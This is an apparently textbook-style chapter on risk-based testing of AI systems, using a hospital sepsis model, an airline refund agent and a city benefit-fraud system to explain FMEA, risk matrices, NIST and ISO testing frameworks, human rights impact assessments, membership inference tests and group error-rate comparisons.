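Reid doubts that assessors can, in practice, calculate software risks by multiplying each one's probability by its cost. Drivers may complain that a car's touchscreen is hard to use, but nobody can predict what that will cost the carmaker. Testers therefore usually rate risks as high, medium or low. People who know the business rate the impact, developers rate the likelihood of failure, and a grid combines the two. Reid adds frequency of use as a third factor, since a feature that runs every minute has more chances to fail than one that runs once a day.

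These ratings are informed guesses, and people have reasons to distort them. Users tend to rate every risk in their own area as high, which makes the ratings useless for setting priorities. Reid advises testers to make everyone use the whole scale. He also advises having them approve the final ratings, so that a customer can't later complain that the testers neglected an area the customer had agreed was low risk.

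FMEA traditionally uses three ratings from 1 to 10:

**risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection**

A high detection rating means that people are unlikely to notice the failure before it does harm. If the laboratory feed stops, the patient's score may stay the same, making the patient look stable. The hospital might rate this failure 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 144. False alerts are common but obvious, so they might get 5, 9 and 2, which multiply to 90.

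### From a risk to a test

ISO 31000 does not explain how to test software, and the older software-testing standards, the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, cover software in general. TS 42119-2, which ISO and IEC published in November 2025, connects the two for AI. It makes risk the main basis for deciding how to test, and gives five forms that the response to a risk can take:

- a general practice, such as continuous testing for a system that can change its behaviour in use
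- a test level, meaning a stage of testing aimed at a particular part, such as the model
- a test type, which examines one quality, such as whether the data are representative
- a review of documents, code or data without running anything
- a technique for designing test cases, with a measure of how much they cover

The specification adds two levels to the usual sequence of unit, integration, system and acceptance testing. Data quality testing examines the data that developers use to produce the model. Model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended use. ISO/IEC consider it essential to repeat these tests periodically after launch. Both normally take place before engineers connect the model to the rest of the system. For example, there is no point in testing how a sepsis model's alerts look on a phone if the model cannot recognise sepsis in the hospital's records.

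Reid gives simple examples of matching. If connecting the parts of a system is a high risk, testers should do integration testing, and if users may struggle with the screen, they should do usability testing. For machine learning he lists dozens of risks and dozens of test types, arranged by area. He pairs only a few of them explicitly, but many of the other matches are clear from the names:

| Risk | Matching test |
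|---|---|
| Biased training data | Unfair data bias testing |
| Unrepresentative training data | Data representativeness testing |
| Incorrectly labelled data | Label correctness testing |
| Faults in the software that prepares the data | Data pipeline testing |
| Model too closely fitted to its training examples | Overfitting testing |
| Inputs that someone has designed to fool the model | Adversarial testing |
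| Changes over time that make the model less accurate | Drift testing |

The ratings determine which tests in the right-hand column a team runs and how thoroughly. For example, few people have a motive to fool a sepsis model, so the hospital might skip adversarial testing and spend the money on checking labels.

Some risks need a response other than testing. ISO/IEC mention accepting a risk, transferring it to someone else or preparing a contingency plan. Reid adds that if a test costs too much, developers can build in a backup, or users can do without the feature.

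### Why the hospital should test on its own patients

The choice of test data can matter more than the choice of technique, as one sepsis prediction model shows. Epic, a US company that sells electronic health record software, supplied the model to hundreds of hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospitals.

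Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the discrimination score from the earlier comparison of refund agents, applied here to patients with and without sepsis. In Michigan it was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Per 1,000 admissions, the results come to:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (66) | 22 | 44 |
| No sepsis (934) | 159 | 775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Doctors had noticed many of the flagged cases themselves. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. It flagged about 38 patients for every one whose treatment it might have sped up.

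The test data can also mislead because doctors who suspect sepsis order blood tests and antibiotics, and these orders appear in the record that the model reads. A model can therefore score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues later examined 77,582 Michigan admissions in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The AUC was 0.62 when they counted predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act.

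Epic overhauled its model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it, the health news outlet STAT reported that October. The Michigan results describe the old version, so they are not evidence of how well the new one works. But they do show that a hospital should test any version on its own patients' records, using only data recorded before staff first acted.

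### A test plan for the sepsis system

The hospital can now fill in a plan. The ratings and thresholds below are illustrative, and who should set such thresholds is a separate question.

| Failure | Likelihood, severity | Test and data | Amount | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses sepsis, or warns after treatment has begun | High, high | Run the system on the hospital's past admissions, cut off when staff first acted | 160 sepsis cases, or about 2,400 admissions | Evidence that it catches more than 70% in time |
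| Raises so many false alerts that nurses ignore them | High, medium | Silent trial: run it on current patients without showing staff the alerts | One month | More than 1 in 4 alerts correct |
| Misses sepsis more often in one group of patients | Medium, high | Split the past admissions by age, sex, ethnicity and existing illness | 160 sepsis cases in each group | More than 70% in every group |
| Freezes when laboratory results stop arriving | Low, high | Disconnect each data feed in a copy of the system | Every feed, several times | A warning to staff within 15 minutes, every time |
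| Gives a correct alert that staff don't act on | Medium, high | Stage alerts during simulated shifts | 59 alerts | None ignored |
| Becomes less accurate over time | Medium, high | Repeat the first test on recent admissions | Every quarter and after each update | Same as the first test |

The thresholds determine how large each test must be. If a system's true catch rate is 80%, a test with 160 cases has about a 90% chance of showing that it catches more than 70%. If staff act on all 59 staged alerts, the zero-failure bound lets the hospital claim that they ignore fewer than 1 in 20, at least in simulations. The old Epic model, which caught 33% of cases and was right in 12% of its alerts, would have fallen far short of the first two thresholds.

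The test in the third row is the hardest to carry out. If a group makes up 5% of admissions, the hospital needs about 48,000 admissions in total, or four years' worth, to collect 160 sepsis cases from that group. It could pool its records with those of other hospitals, or decide that nurses will keep screening these patients by hand. Otherwise it has to record the uncertainty as a residual risk and decide whether to accept that risk.

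False alerts have only medium severity in the table because one false alert does little harm. But frequent false alerts (the second row) can also lead to missed cases (the first row). Nurses who have answered seven false alarms may be slow to answer the eighth alarm, even if it is correct. A list that treats each failure separately tends to hide such links.

### Running the tests and reassessing

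Suppose the system passes the first test but only one alert in six is correct. The hospital can raise the cut-off so that fewer patients trigger an alert, but the system will then miss more cases of sepsis. ISO/IEC warn that treating one risk can cause or increase another. The hospital therefore has to repeat the first test after changing the cut-off, preferably on admissions it did not use to choose the new cut-off.

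Reid explains that when a test passes, testers lower their estimate of how likely the failure is, even though the test hasn't changed the system. The impact usually stays the same. If the estimate is still too high, they keep testing until it falls below the agreed stopping level. When a test fails, the risk has become an actual problem that someone must deal with. Defects also tend to cluster, so Reid recommends testing nearby parts of the system more thoroughly. For example, if the sepsis score freezes when one laboratory feed stops, the hospital should suspect the other feeds too.

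Repairs also change the ratings. An alarm that sounds whenever a feed stops might lower the detection rating for a frozen score from 8 to 2, and the risk priority number from 144 to 36. Before using the lower risk priority number, the hospital should disconnect the feed again to check that the alarm works.

The same procedure leads to very different tests for the airline's refund agent. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to attack it, so adversarial testing moves from the bottom of the list to the top. To check whether the agent skips identity checks, the airline needs to run thousands of simulated calls, mostly from callers who volunteer a booking reference. It also has to repeat identical requests, because customers with the same claim should get the same answer. It does not need an AUC or a year of old patient records, and it can test much of its payment rule as ordinary software.

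### Starting from objectives instead of hazards

The US standards institute has proposed a broader way to design an assessment. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a first public draft, numbered AI 200-2, in August and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages:

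- "Articulate and organize": the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
- "Define and construct": it decides what to measure and how.
- "Apply and measure": it carries out the tests.
- "Synthesize and interrogate": it works out what the results mean for its decisions.

The result is a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of Events and Tools for testing a system. These generate data on what NIST calls Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the hospital, the silent trial might be an Event, and one concept might be whether an alert comes early enough to be useful.

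A list of hazards would probably omit the possibility that the system makes no difference, because a useless system need not hurt anyone. If the hospital listed objectives instead, it would include earlier treatment and would have to measure how much sooner patients receive antibiotics. In Michigan, the count of 183 patients came closest to measuring this and was more informative than the AUC.

The framework has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. NIST had planned the same approach in its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation*, where it explained that it would not prescribe tests because AI and testing methods are changing rapidly. The drawback of this flexibility is that two hospitals could both follow the framework, measure different things and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

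### What different kinds of test found in NIST's pilot

NIST has also tried several kinds of test on the same applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with three scenarios, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for protecting private information. In Meal Planner, it had to suggest recipes that fit a person's diet, and in Pathfinder, it had to give travel advice without inventing facts.

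Each scenario had three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST put a fixed set of questions to the application. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they would in ordinary life, for example to plan a trip. Annotators then judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

The appendices that NIST (2025) published with the report contain example scores for one application in each scenario. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk:

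| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST cautions against comparing the applications with one another. Each application's worst score, though, came from a different kind of test. An evaluator who used only model testing would have considered the travel application almost free of risk, and one who used only field testing would have missed the meal planner's worst results. The fixed questions for the meal planner mentioned a nut allergy and coeliac disease, while field testers asked about their own diets, which may explain part of the difference.

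The pilot is too small to show which kind of test is best. Model testing used only three to eight questions per scenario. Its scores came from annotators alone, while the scores for the other tests also included testers' opinions, which could differ sharply from the annotators' judgements. In the field test of TV Spoilers, the testers' answers gave a risk of 5.00, while the annotators' labels gave 3.58. For the other two applications, the testers saw less risk than the annotators.

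Before calibration, trained annotators made 741 judgements about whether an application had failed by breaking its rules, and in 111 of them (15%) they could not tell. Hospitals face the same difficulty when doctors disagree about whether a patient had sepsis.

### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

The high, medium and low grid that testers use, called a risk matrix, can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the airline rates an error's likelihood as high if it affects more than 1 request in 100, and medium if it affects between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. It rates a cost as medium if it is between $100 and $10,000. One error affects 1 request in 90 and costs $110 each time. Another affects 1 in 110 and costs $9,000 each time. Both costs are medium, but the first error ranks higher because its likelihood is high and the second's is medium. Yet the first costs the airline an average of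 $1.22 per request and the second about $82, or 67 times as much.

Cox (2008) analysed such errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. When frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Many AI systems have this pattern. The refund agent often makes small errors in refund amounts but rarely gives an account to an impostor.

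FMEA's risk priority number has a similar weakness because it multiplies ratings that only indicate order. A failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection scores 60, while one rated 4 on all three scores 64. The failure with the score of 64 would get higher priority, although the other might kill someone.

Reid accepts that the scores are only relative. On a scale of 1 to 3, a "high, high" risk scores 9 and a "low, low" risk scores 1, but the first doesn't necessarily need nine times as much testing. On a scale of 1 to 5, the same risks would score 25 and 1. He thinks informed guesses are good enough in practice because the differences between risks are usually large.

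That is a fair defence of using a matrix to separate the corners of the grid, but the matrix still hides the enormous difference in cost between the airline's two errors. The airline can avoid this by estimating a range for each likelihood and cost wherever it has data, and multiplying those ranges. For harms that no one can price, the hospital could test for every failure that might kill a patient, however unlikely it seems, and use the matrix only to rank the rest.

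### Hazards that nobody listed

A hazard that is missing from the list gets no test, however accurately the listed hazards are rated. Testers therefore also run some tests that do not depend on the list. One method is exploratory testing, in which a tester uses the results of each test to design the next instead of following a script. Reid recommends it where requirements are incomplete, as they always are for an agent that answers free text.

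Red teaming has a similar purpose. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, a NIST official explains that model testing verifies the abilities a developer has described, while red teaming looks for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Later tests can then examine the findings. As with stress tests, a red team's successes do not show how common a problem is. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends combining the method with wider testing and asks red teams to consider effects that appear only after sustained use, such as changes in how people behave.

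The sepsis system could have an effect of this kind. Nurses who trust it might examine patients less often, and then its misses would do more harm than they did in any test. Past records can't reveal this, and neither can a silent trial, because the nurses never see an alert. The hospital would have to observe a few wards where the system is live. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, describes field tests and red-teaming exercises for this purpose, carried out where people use a system.

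Field trials are more likely to reveal common unforeseen problems than rare ones. If a problem affects 1 admission in 10,000, a month's trial with 1,000 admissions has less than a 10% chance of including even one case, and someone still has to notice it. A live trial also exposes patients to the hazards it is meant to reveal, so it makes sense to start with the tests that don't.

### When finishing the procedure replaces judgement

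Marks, a consultant who has spent much of his career assessing technology risk, has seen organisations become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Answering the questions becomes a formality, and managers assume a passing score means someone has dealt with the problem.

He reports that NIST's draft warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. If the hospital judged its wards by how quickly they answered alerts, nurses could dismiss alerts from their phones without visiting the patient, which would improve the figures but make patients no safer.

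Before relying on a result, Marks would ask four questions: what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose those measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the answer, and what they did not test. He considers them especially important when a supplier has done the testing. A hospital that had asked these questions about Epic's reported AUC would have learned whose patients the figure described and whether it included predictions made after treatment began.

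The people who wrote a test plan are badly placed to see what it leaves out, which is a reason to have it reviewed independently. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and Lai (2026) developed a procedure for outside reviewers to examine both how an organisation builds and uses a system and what results the system produces. They applied it to a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and another that helps a public agency allocate housing, and they interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the procedure was usable in different organisations and could uncover problems specific to each system.

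Two trials by the procedure's own designers are weak evidence for it, and an outside reviewer can also fill in a checklist without thinking. Reviewers are more likely to use their own judgement if the hospital lets them see patients' records as well as the finished report, and gives them time to run a few tests that aren't in the plan.

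## How are risks to privacy and human rights identified and tested?

Suppose a city wants an AI system to look for fraud among its 10,000 housing benefit claimants. The system scores each claim, and the city stops payments on flagged claims until a caseworker has investigated them. An engineer would begin a risk assessment with the parts that could fail, such as the link to the tax records, while a human rights assessor would begin with a list of rights and the people whose rights the system could affect. The difference matters because claimants can lose their rent money, with no explanation and no way to appeal, even when every part works as designed.

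The EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA, 2025) identifies decisions about public benefits and asylum as sensitive areas where AI can profoundly affect people's rights. Testers can measure some of these effects, such as how often a benefits system flags honest claimants. But whether a city may use tax records to flag claimants is a legal question that testing can't answer.

### Starting from rights and affected groups

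HUDERIA is an assessment of an AI system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains the general method and a set of reference lists. The ministers of the Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, approved the method in February 2025 and the lists in February 2026. The lists name 17 areas of concern, including privacy, equality, access to justice, and physical and mental integrity. Each entry gives examples of how AI could do harm and cites the treaty articles that may apply.

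The city would go through the areas one by one and ask who could be harmed. Under privacy, it might find that the system reveals who stays overnight in a claimant's home, which affects partners and lodgers who never applied for anything. Under equality, it might find that the system wrongly flags claimants born abroad more often than others. Under access to justice, it would check whether claimants can learn why the system flagged them, since they can't challenge the decision otherwise. The Council of Europe also asks about the people who operate a system, so the city should consider whether it puts caseworkers under excessive surveillance or stress.

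An engineer who listed component failures would probably find the wrong flags but could easily overlook the lodgers and the missing explanations. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives another example that such a list would not contain. A companion robot in a school may suggest values to the children who talk to it, which could affect their freedom of thought and religion even if the robot never malfunctions.

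### The four stages of HUDERIA

HUDERIA is not legally binding, and organisations may use only parts of it or change the order. The first stage is a context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. The city describes the system and the people it affects, then looks for risk factors, conditions linked to a higher chance of harm without necessarily causing it. Some come from the setting, such as a history of discrimination in benefit investigations. Others come from the design, such as incomplete training data, or from how the city uses the system, such as caseworkers relying too much on its output. The city then maps these factors to possible harms and decides how much further work the system needs.

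This decision, called triage, can end the assessment early, either because the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights or because the city abandons it as incompatible with human rights. The Council of Europe provides "zero questions" to help decide whether to build the system at all. One is whether existing methods could solve the problem better. For example, if most overpayments go to claimants who forget to report a pay rise, reminder letters might work better.

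In the second stage, stakeholder engagement, the city consults people the system may affect. It should consider including those who face the greatest risk and those with the least influence over the design. The assessors also reflect on how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. A team whose members have never claimed benefits may not realise that a two-week suspension can lead to an eviction.

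The third stage is the risk and impact assessment, in which the team works out how each harm could occur and how bad it would be. In the last stage, the team writes a mitigation plan that lists responses in order of preference: avoiding the harm, reducing it, restoring people to their earlier situation, and compensating them. The city could avoid the worst harm by continuing to pay claimants during an investigation. It could reduce wrong flags with a second check, repay any money it withheld, and compensate people for costs such as late rent fees. The city then repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

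The Council of Europe has developed some of these stages further than others. Its April 2026 edition contains detailed lists for COBRA, but the questions for stakeholder engagement were still to come.

### Ranking harms that have no price

The Council of Europe compares harms by four measures:

- Scale is how serious the harm is for the people who suffer it.
- Scope is how many people it affects and for how long.
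- Reversibility is how far those people can return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.
- Probability is how likely the harm is.

The first three make up severity. Scope also includes exposure, the share of a group that a harm reaches. For example, a benefit system may affect few of a city's residents but most of the poorest.

These measures can reverse a ranking based on money. Suppose the benefit system could cause two harms:

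| | Underpayment | Exposed addresses |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 2,000 claimants each receive €50 too little | Letters reveal the new addresses of 20 people to violent former partners |
| Cost | €100,000 | €20,000 in compensation |
| Probability | 60% | 10% |
| Expected cost | €60,000 | €2,000 |
| Scale | Minor | Possible injury or death |
| Scope | 2,000 people for a month | 20 people for years |
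| Reversibility | Complete, with a second payment | Little or none |

The underpayment is 30 times as important as the exposed addresses if the risks are ranked by expected cost. But the exposed addresses clearly come first if the ranking is based on how grave the harm is and whether it can be reversed, even though they affect fewer people and are less likely.

The Council of Europe sets no formula for combining the four measures. An earlier proposal did. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared it at the Council's request. There, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, calculated

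**risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood**

The proposal scores gravity (its term for scale) and likelihood from 1 to 4 for any harm that could occur. If the underpayment gets 1 for gravity, 2 for the number of people affected and 3 for likelihood, its index is the sum, 6. The exposed addresses might get 4, 1 and 2, for an index of 7. The proposal's worked example rates 6 as a moderate risk and 7 as a high one.

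Adding scores still lets a high likelihood make up for low gravity. If the number of people affected scores 1 in both cases, a catastrophic but unlikely harm totals 6 (4 + 1 + 1), and so does a minor but very likely one (1 + 1 + 4). Leslie and colleagues intended the index only for an early estimate of how much work an assessment needs. To decide which harms to address first, they followed United Nations guidance and either left probability out or considered it after severity. The adopted method uses both probability and severity to make that decision.

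### Three privacy risks and their measures

For privacy, the EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) links particular risks to technical measures. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It wrote the guidance for those institutions, which follow their own data protection regulation, but a city could borrow the technical advice. Three of its risks apply directly to the benefit system:

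| Risk | Some of the measures | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate output about a person | Better training data, tests with unusual cases, human review | Accuracy, precision, recall |
| Disclosure of training data | Less personal data, broader categories, added noise, artificial data | None in the guidance; testers can measure how often an attack succeeds |
| Bias from unrepresentative data | Comparing the training data with the real population, giving underrepresented groups more weight | Error rates for each group |

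In data protection law, "accuracy" means that the information about a person is correct, while in AI development it means the share of a system's answers that are right, which the EDPS calls "statistical accuracy". Suppose 200 of the 10,000 claimants are committing fraud, and the system flags 150 of them along with 392 honest claimants. Its statistical accuracy is 95.6%, but it has placed 392 people under false suspicion. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 28%. Recall, the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags, is 75%.

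Better training data would reduce such errors, but the EDPS notes that language models can invent facts about people even when trained on good data. It recommends human review and suggests checking whether a method without machine learning could do the same task.

To limit the disclosure of training data, the EDPS recommends collecting less of it and making it less specific, for example by using postcodes instead of street addresses and age brackets instead of exact ages. Developers can also stop a language model from copying its training text word for word, but this offers limited protection because the model may still give the same facts in other words. The title of the paper that the EDPS cites for this measure includes the phrase "false sense of privacy".

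The main measure against bias is to compare the training data with the people the system will assess. If most training cases come from one district, the system may perform poorly elsewhere. Removing claimants' birthplaces from the data may not prevent discrimination, because other details can stand in for birthplace. The EDPS gives the example of a postcode acting as a proxy for household income.

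### Testing whether a model reveals who was in its training data

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. For many models this would reveal little. But if the city trained its system on people it had investigated for fraud, anyone who learned that a neighbour's record was in the data would also learn that the neighbour had been investigated.

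The attack works because models often make predictions with higher confidence on records from their training data. To test for it, the city could take 1,000 records from the training data and 1,000 similar records that the developers left out. A tester gives the model each record, notes the model's confidence, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the confidence is above a cut-off. The tester then checks which guesses were right. In stronger versions of the test, the tester also trains comparison models with and without a given record to learn how much difference the record makes.

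An average result can hide a serious leak. Suppose that with a loose cut-off, the tester guesses correctly for 1,100 of the 2,000 records, or 55%, which is barely better than tossing a coin. With a very strict cut-off, however, the tester flags only 31 records, and 30 of them are from the training data, so a person whose record is flagged was almost certainly in that data. Testers should therefore report an attack's average success and also how many training records it identifies when it wrongly flags very few others.

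How much a real attacker learns also depends on what share of the population is in the training data. If 1,000 of the city's 100,000 residents were in it, the strict cut-off would pick out about 30 of them and 99 other residents. Only 23% of the people picked out would be in the training data, compared with 1% of people chosen at random. An attacker who already had reason to suspect that a neighbour was in the data would end up much more certain than that.

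A model that withstands the attack has withstood only that attack, and someone may invent a better one. Differential privacy offers a stronger assurance. Developers add controlled randomness so that no single record can change the model's behaviour much. In its strictest form, it guarantees for every possible attack that

**share of training records identified ≤ e^ε × share of other records wrongly accused**

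where ε (epsilon) measures how much one record can matter. With ε = 1, an attack that wrongly accuses 1 in 1,000 people can identify at most 2.7 in 1,000 training records, far fewer than the 30 in the example. The disadvantage is that added noise can make the system less accurate, often most of all for small groups. The city would then have to repeat its tests for inaccurate output and bias.

### Comparing error rates between groups

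To test for discrimination, the city calculates the system's error rates separately for each group. Suppose that 8,000 claimants were born in the country and 2,000 were born abroad, and that 2% of each group commit fraud. The system's 392 wrong flags might divide as follows:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 7,840 | 1,960 |
| Wrongly flagged | 196 | 196 |
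| False positive rate | 2.5% | 10% |
| Fraudulent claimants | 160 | 40 |
| Missed | 40 | 10 |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |

The system wrongly flags the same number of people in both groups, but an honest claimant born abroad is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. Comparing groups of different sizes therefore requires false positive rates. The EDPS describes the test as comparing numbers of false positives, although it calls the metric "False Positive Rate (FPR) Parity".

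Small groups also make the comparison uncertain. If the city tested only 50 honest claimants born abroad, it would expect five wrong flags, but chance could easily produce anywhere from one to nine, or a measured rate of 2% to 18%. At the low end, the city might see no difference from the 2.5% in the other group. The test also requires data on where claimants were born, so the city may have to collect more sensitive information to check that it treats people equally.

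The records used to check the system's answers can be biased too. The city knows about fraud only in cases that somebody investigated. If caseworkers used to investigate people born abroad more often, they will have found more of the fraud in that group, and undiscovered fraud by other claimants will count as honest behaviour. A system that repeats the caseworkers' habits would then look more accurate than it is.

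Even with perfect data, the city has to decide which kind of equality it wants. Suppose that 1% of one group and 4% of another commit fraud, and that in both groups the system wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants and catches 80% of fraudulent ones. The error rates are equal, but a flag is correct 14% of the time in the first group and 40% of the time in the second. When fraud rates differ, an imperfect system of this kind can make flags equally reliable for both groups only if its error rates are unequal, and a test cannot show which inequality is fairer.

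### The two assessments that European law requires

A city in the EU would have to carry out two impact assessments for this system. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment, and Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment.

| | Data protection | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data | Public bodies and private providers of public services, for most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III; anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance |
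| When | Before any use of data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk | Before the first use of the system |
| What it must cover | The purpose, whether the use is necessary and proportionate, the risks, and the protective measures | How, how long and how often the organisation will use the system; affected groups; possible harms; human oversight; the response if harm occurs |

The first assessment applies in any sector but only to personal data, while the second covers all fundamental rights but applies to fewer organisations. An airline with a refund agent might need the first but would not normally need the second. A public hospital that used AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first would probably need both.

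According to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the rights assessment complements a data protection assessment that already meets some of its requirements, so organisations don't have to repeat that work. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from Catalonia, combines the two. It has separate headings for the legal basis, for necessity and proportionality, and for the opinions of the people whose data the organisation uses.

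The rights assessment is the newer of the two, and its form is not yet final. The European Commission opened a draft questionnaire to public comment on 16 November 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Organisations will have to send their completed forms to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on products, and update their answers when the facts change. Karathanasis (2026) reports in *The FRIA in EU AI Act* that legislators kept the requirement despite industry pressure to abolish it, but postponed it to December 2027.

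An organisation must do the rights assessment only if its system counts as high-risk AI. FRA (2025) argues that regulators should interpret "AI" broadly, because even fairly simple systems can discriminate, and should apply the exceptions to the high-risk category narrowly. Otherwise, a city could avoid the assessment by arguing that its fraud score is only a simple calculation.

### What a good test result leaves open

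The city can use its tests to estimate how often the system flags honest claimants, whether it treats groups differently, and how much of the training data a known attack can reveal. The tests cannot establish whether the system is lawful, necessary or proportionate. The system is lawful only if the law allows the city to use tax records to look for benefit fraud. It is necessary only if no less intrusive method would work as well, and proportionate only if its benefits justify the intrusion.

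Test results still matter to these questions, mainly because a bad result can settle them. If the system found no more fraud than random checks, the city could hardly call it necessary. The system passes this test, since 150 of the 542 claims it flags are fraudulent, while random checks of 542 claims would find about 11. But this doesn't show that the city needs the system, because reminder letters might prevent more overpayments without any profiling.

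A perfectly accurate system can still violate privacy. Suppose the city adds mobile phone locations and hourly electricity readings, and the system then flags all 200 fraudulent claimants and nobody else. Every error rate is now zero for every group. To achieve this, the city has recorded where 9,800 honest people sleep. It could use the same data to work out who has a new partner, who works at night and who has been in hospital. The Council of Europe considers it a serious risk to privacy to collect vast amounts of personal data, even openly, or to use AI to infer private facts.

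In this example, the data that make the system more accurate also make it more intrusive. The EDPS acknowledges this conflict. An AI system needs enough personal data to work properly, but the law limits an organisation to the data necessary for its purpose. The city therefore can't justify using the electricity readings just by showing that they improve the results.

### The objection to scoring rights

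Many human rights lawyers object to risk scores because scoring implies that enough benefit can make up for a violation. If the benefit system saves the city €5 million a year but wrongly evicts three families, it might pass a cost-benefit analysis, even though the families' rights do not depend on the savings. Leslie and colleagues agree that quantified cost-benefit analysis cannot capture risks to human rights, and that no right ranks above another in advance, although their own index adds up scores.

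Averaging ratings across rights makes the problem worse. If an assessor rates the risk to four rights as 1, 1, 1 and 4 on a four-point scale, the average is 1.75, which looks low even though one right faces the highest risk. Some newer methods avoid this. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free tool from the Catalan data protection authority that also rates each right separately.

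Defenders of scoring reply that the legal tests come first and that scores only rank the risks that remain. If the city has no legal basis for using tax records, it must stop, whatever the score. If the system passes, the city still has limited time and money, so it needs a way to decide whether to fix the letters that could expose addresses before the €50 underpayments. A scale can also limit how far likelihood offsets severity. In a matrix that the EDPS reproduces, a harm of the highest severity is a very high risk, however unlikely it is.

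The reply is convincing as long as organisations keep to that order, but HUDERIA does not clearly separate the two steps. At the triage stage, the Council of Europe asks whether a system is incompatible with human rights and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. It leaves the choice of method to the authorities or the project team, so a team that wants to launch its system could concentrate on the second question. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the non-profit law centre ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns of a similar temptation to reduce the assessment to a checklist.

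The law does allow some weighing. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, nothing can justify torture, but a state may limit privacy if the limit has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Judging proportionality involves comparing the intrusion with its purpose, much as scoring does, but unlike scoring, it requires the city to give its reasons, which a claimant can challenge in court.

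## Who decides how reliable is reliable enough?

The hospital's test plan required evidence that the sepsis system catches more than 70% of cases in time. No law set that figure, and another hospital could have asked for 60% or 90%. Engineers set such thresholds in three main ways: they fix a limit on the failure rate, reduce the risk until further reductions cost too much, or compare the system with the people it replaces. The EU's AI Act does not specify which method to use. Both the Act and the draft European standard on managing AI risks leave the number to the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market.

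### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, has four safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest. Each level is a range of failure rates, measured in one of two ways. If a safety function has to act no more than once a year, as an emergency shutdown might, engineers use its average probability of a dangerous failure per demand. If it acts more often or works continuously, like a car's brake control, they use its dangerous failures per hour.

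| Level | On demand: dangerous failures per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

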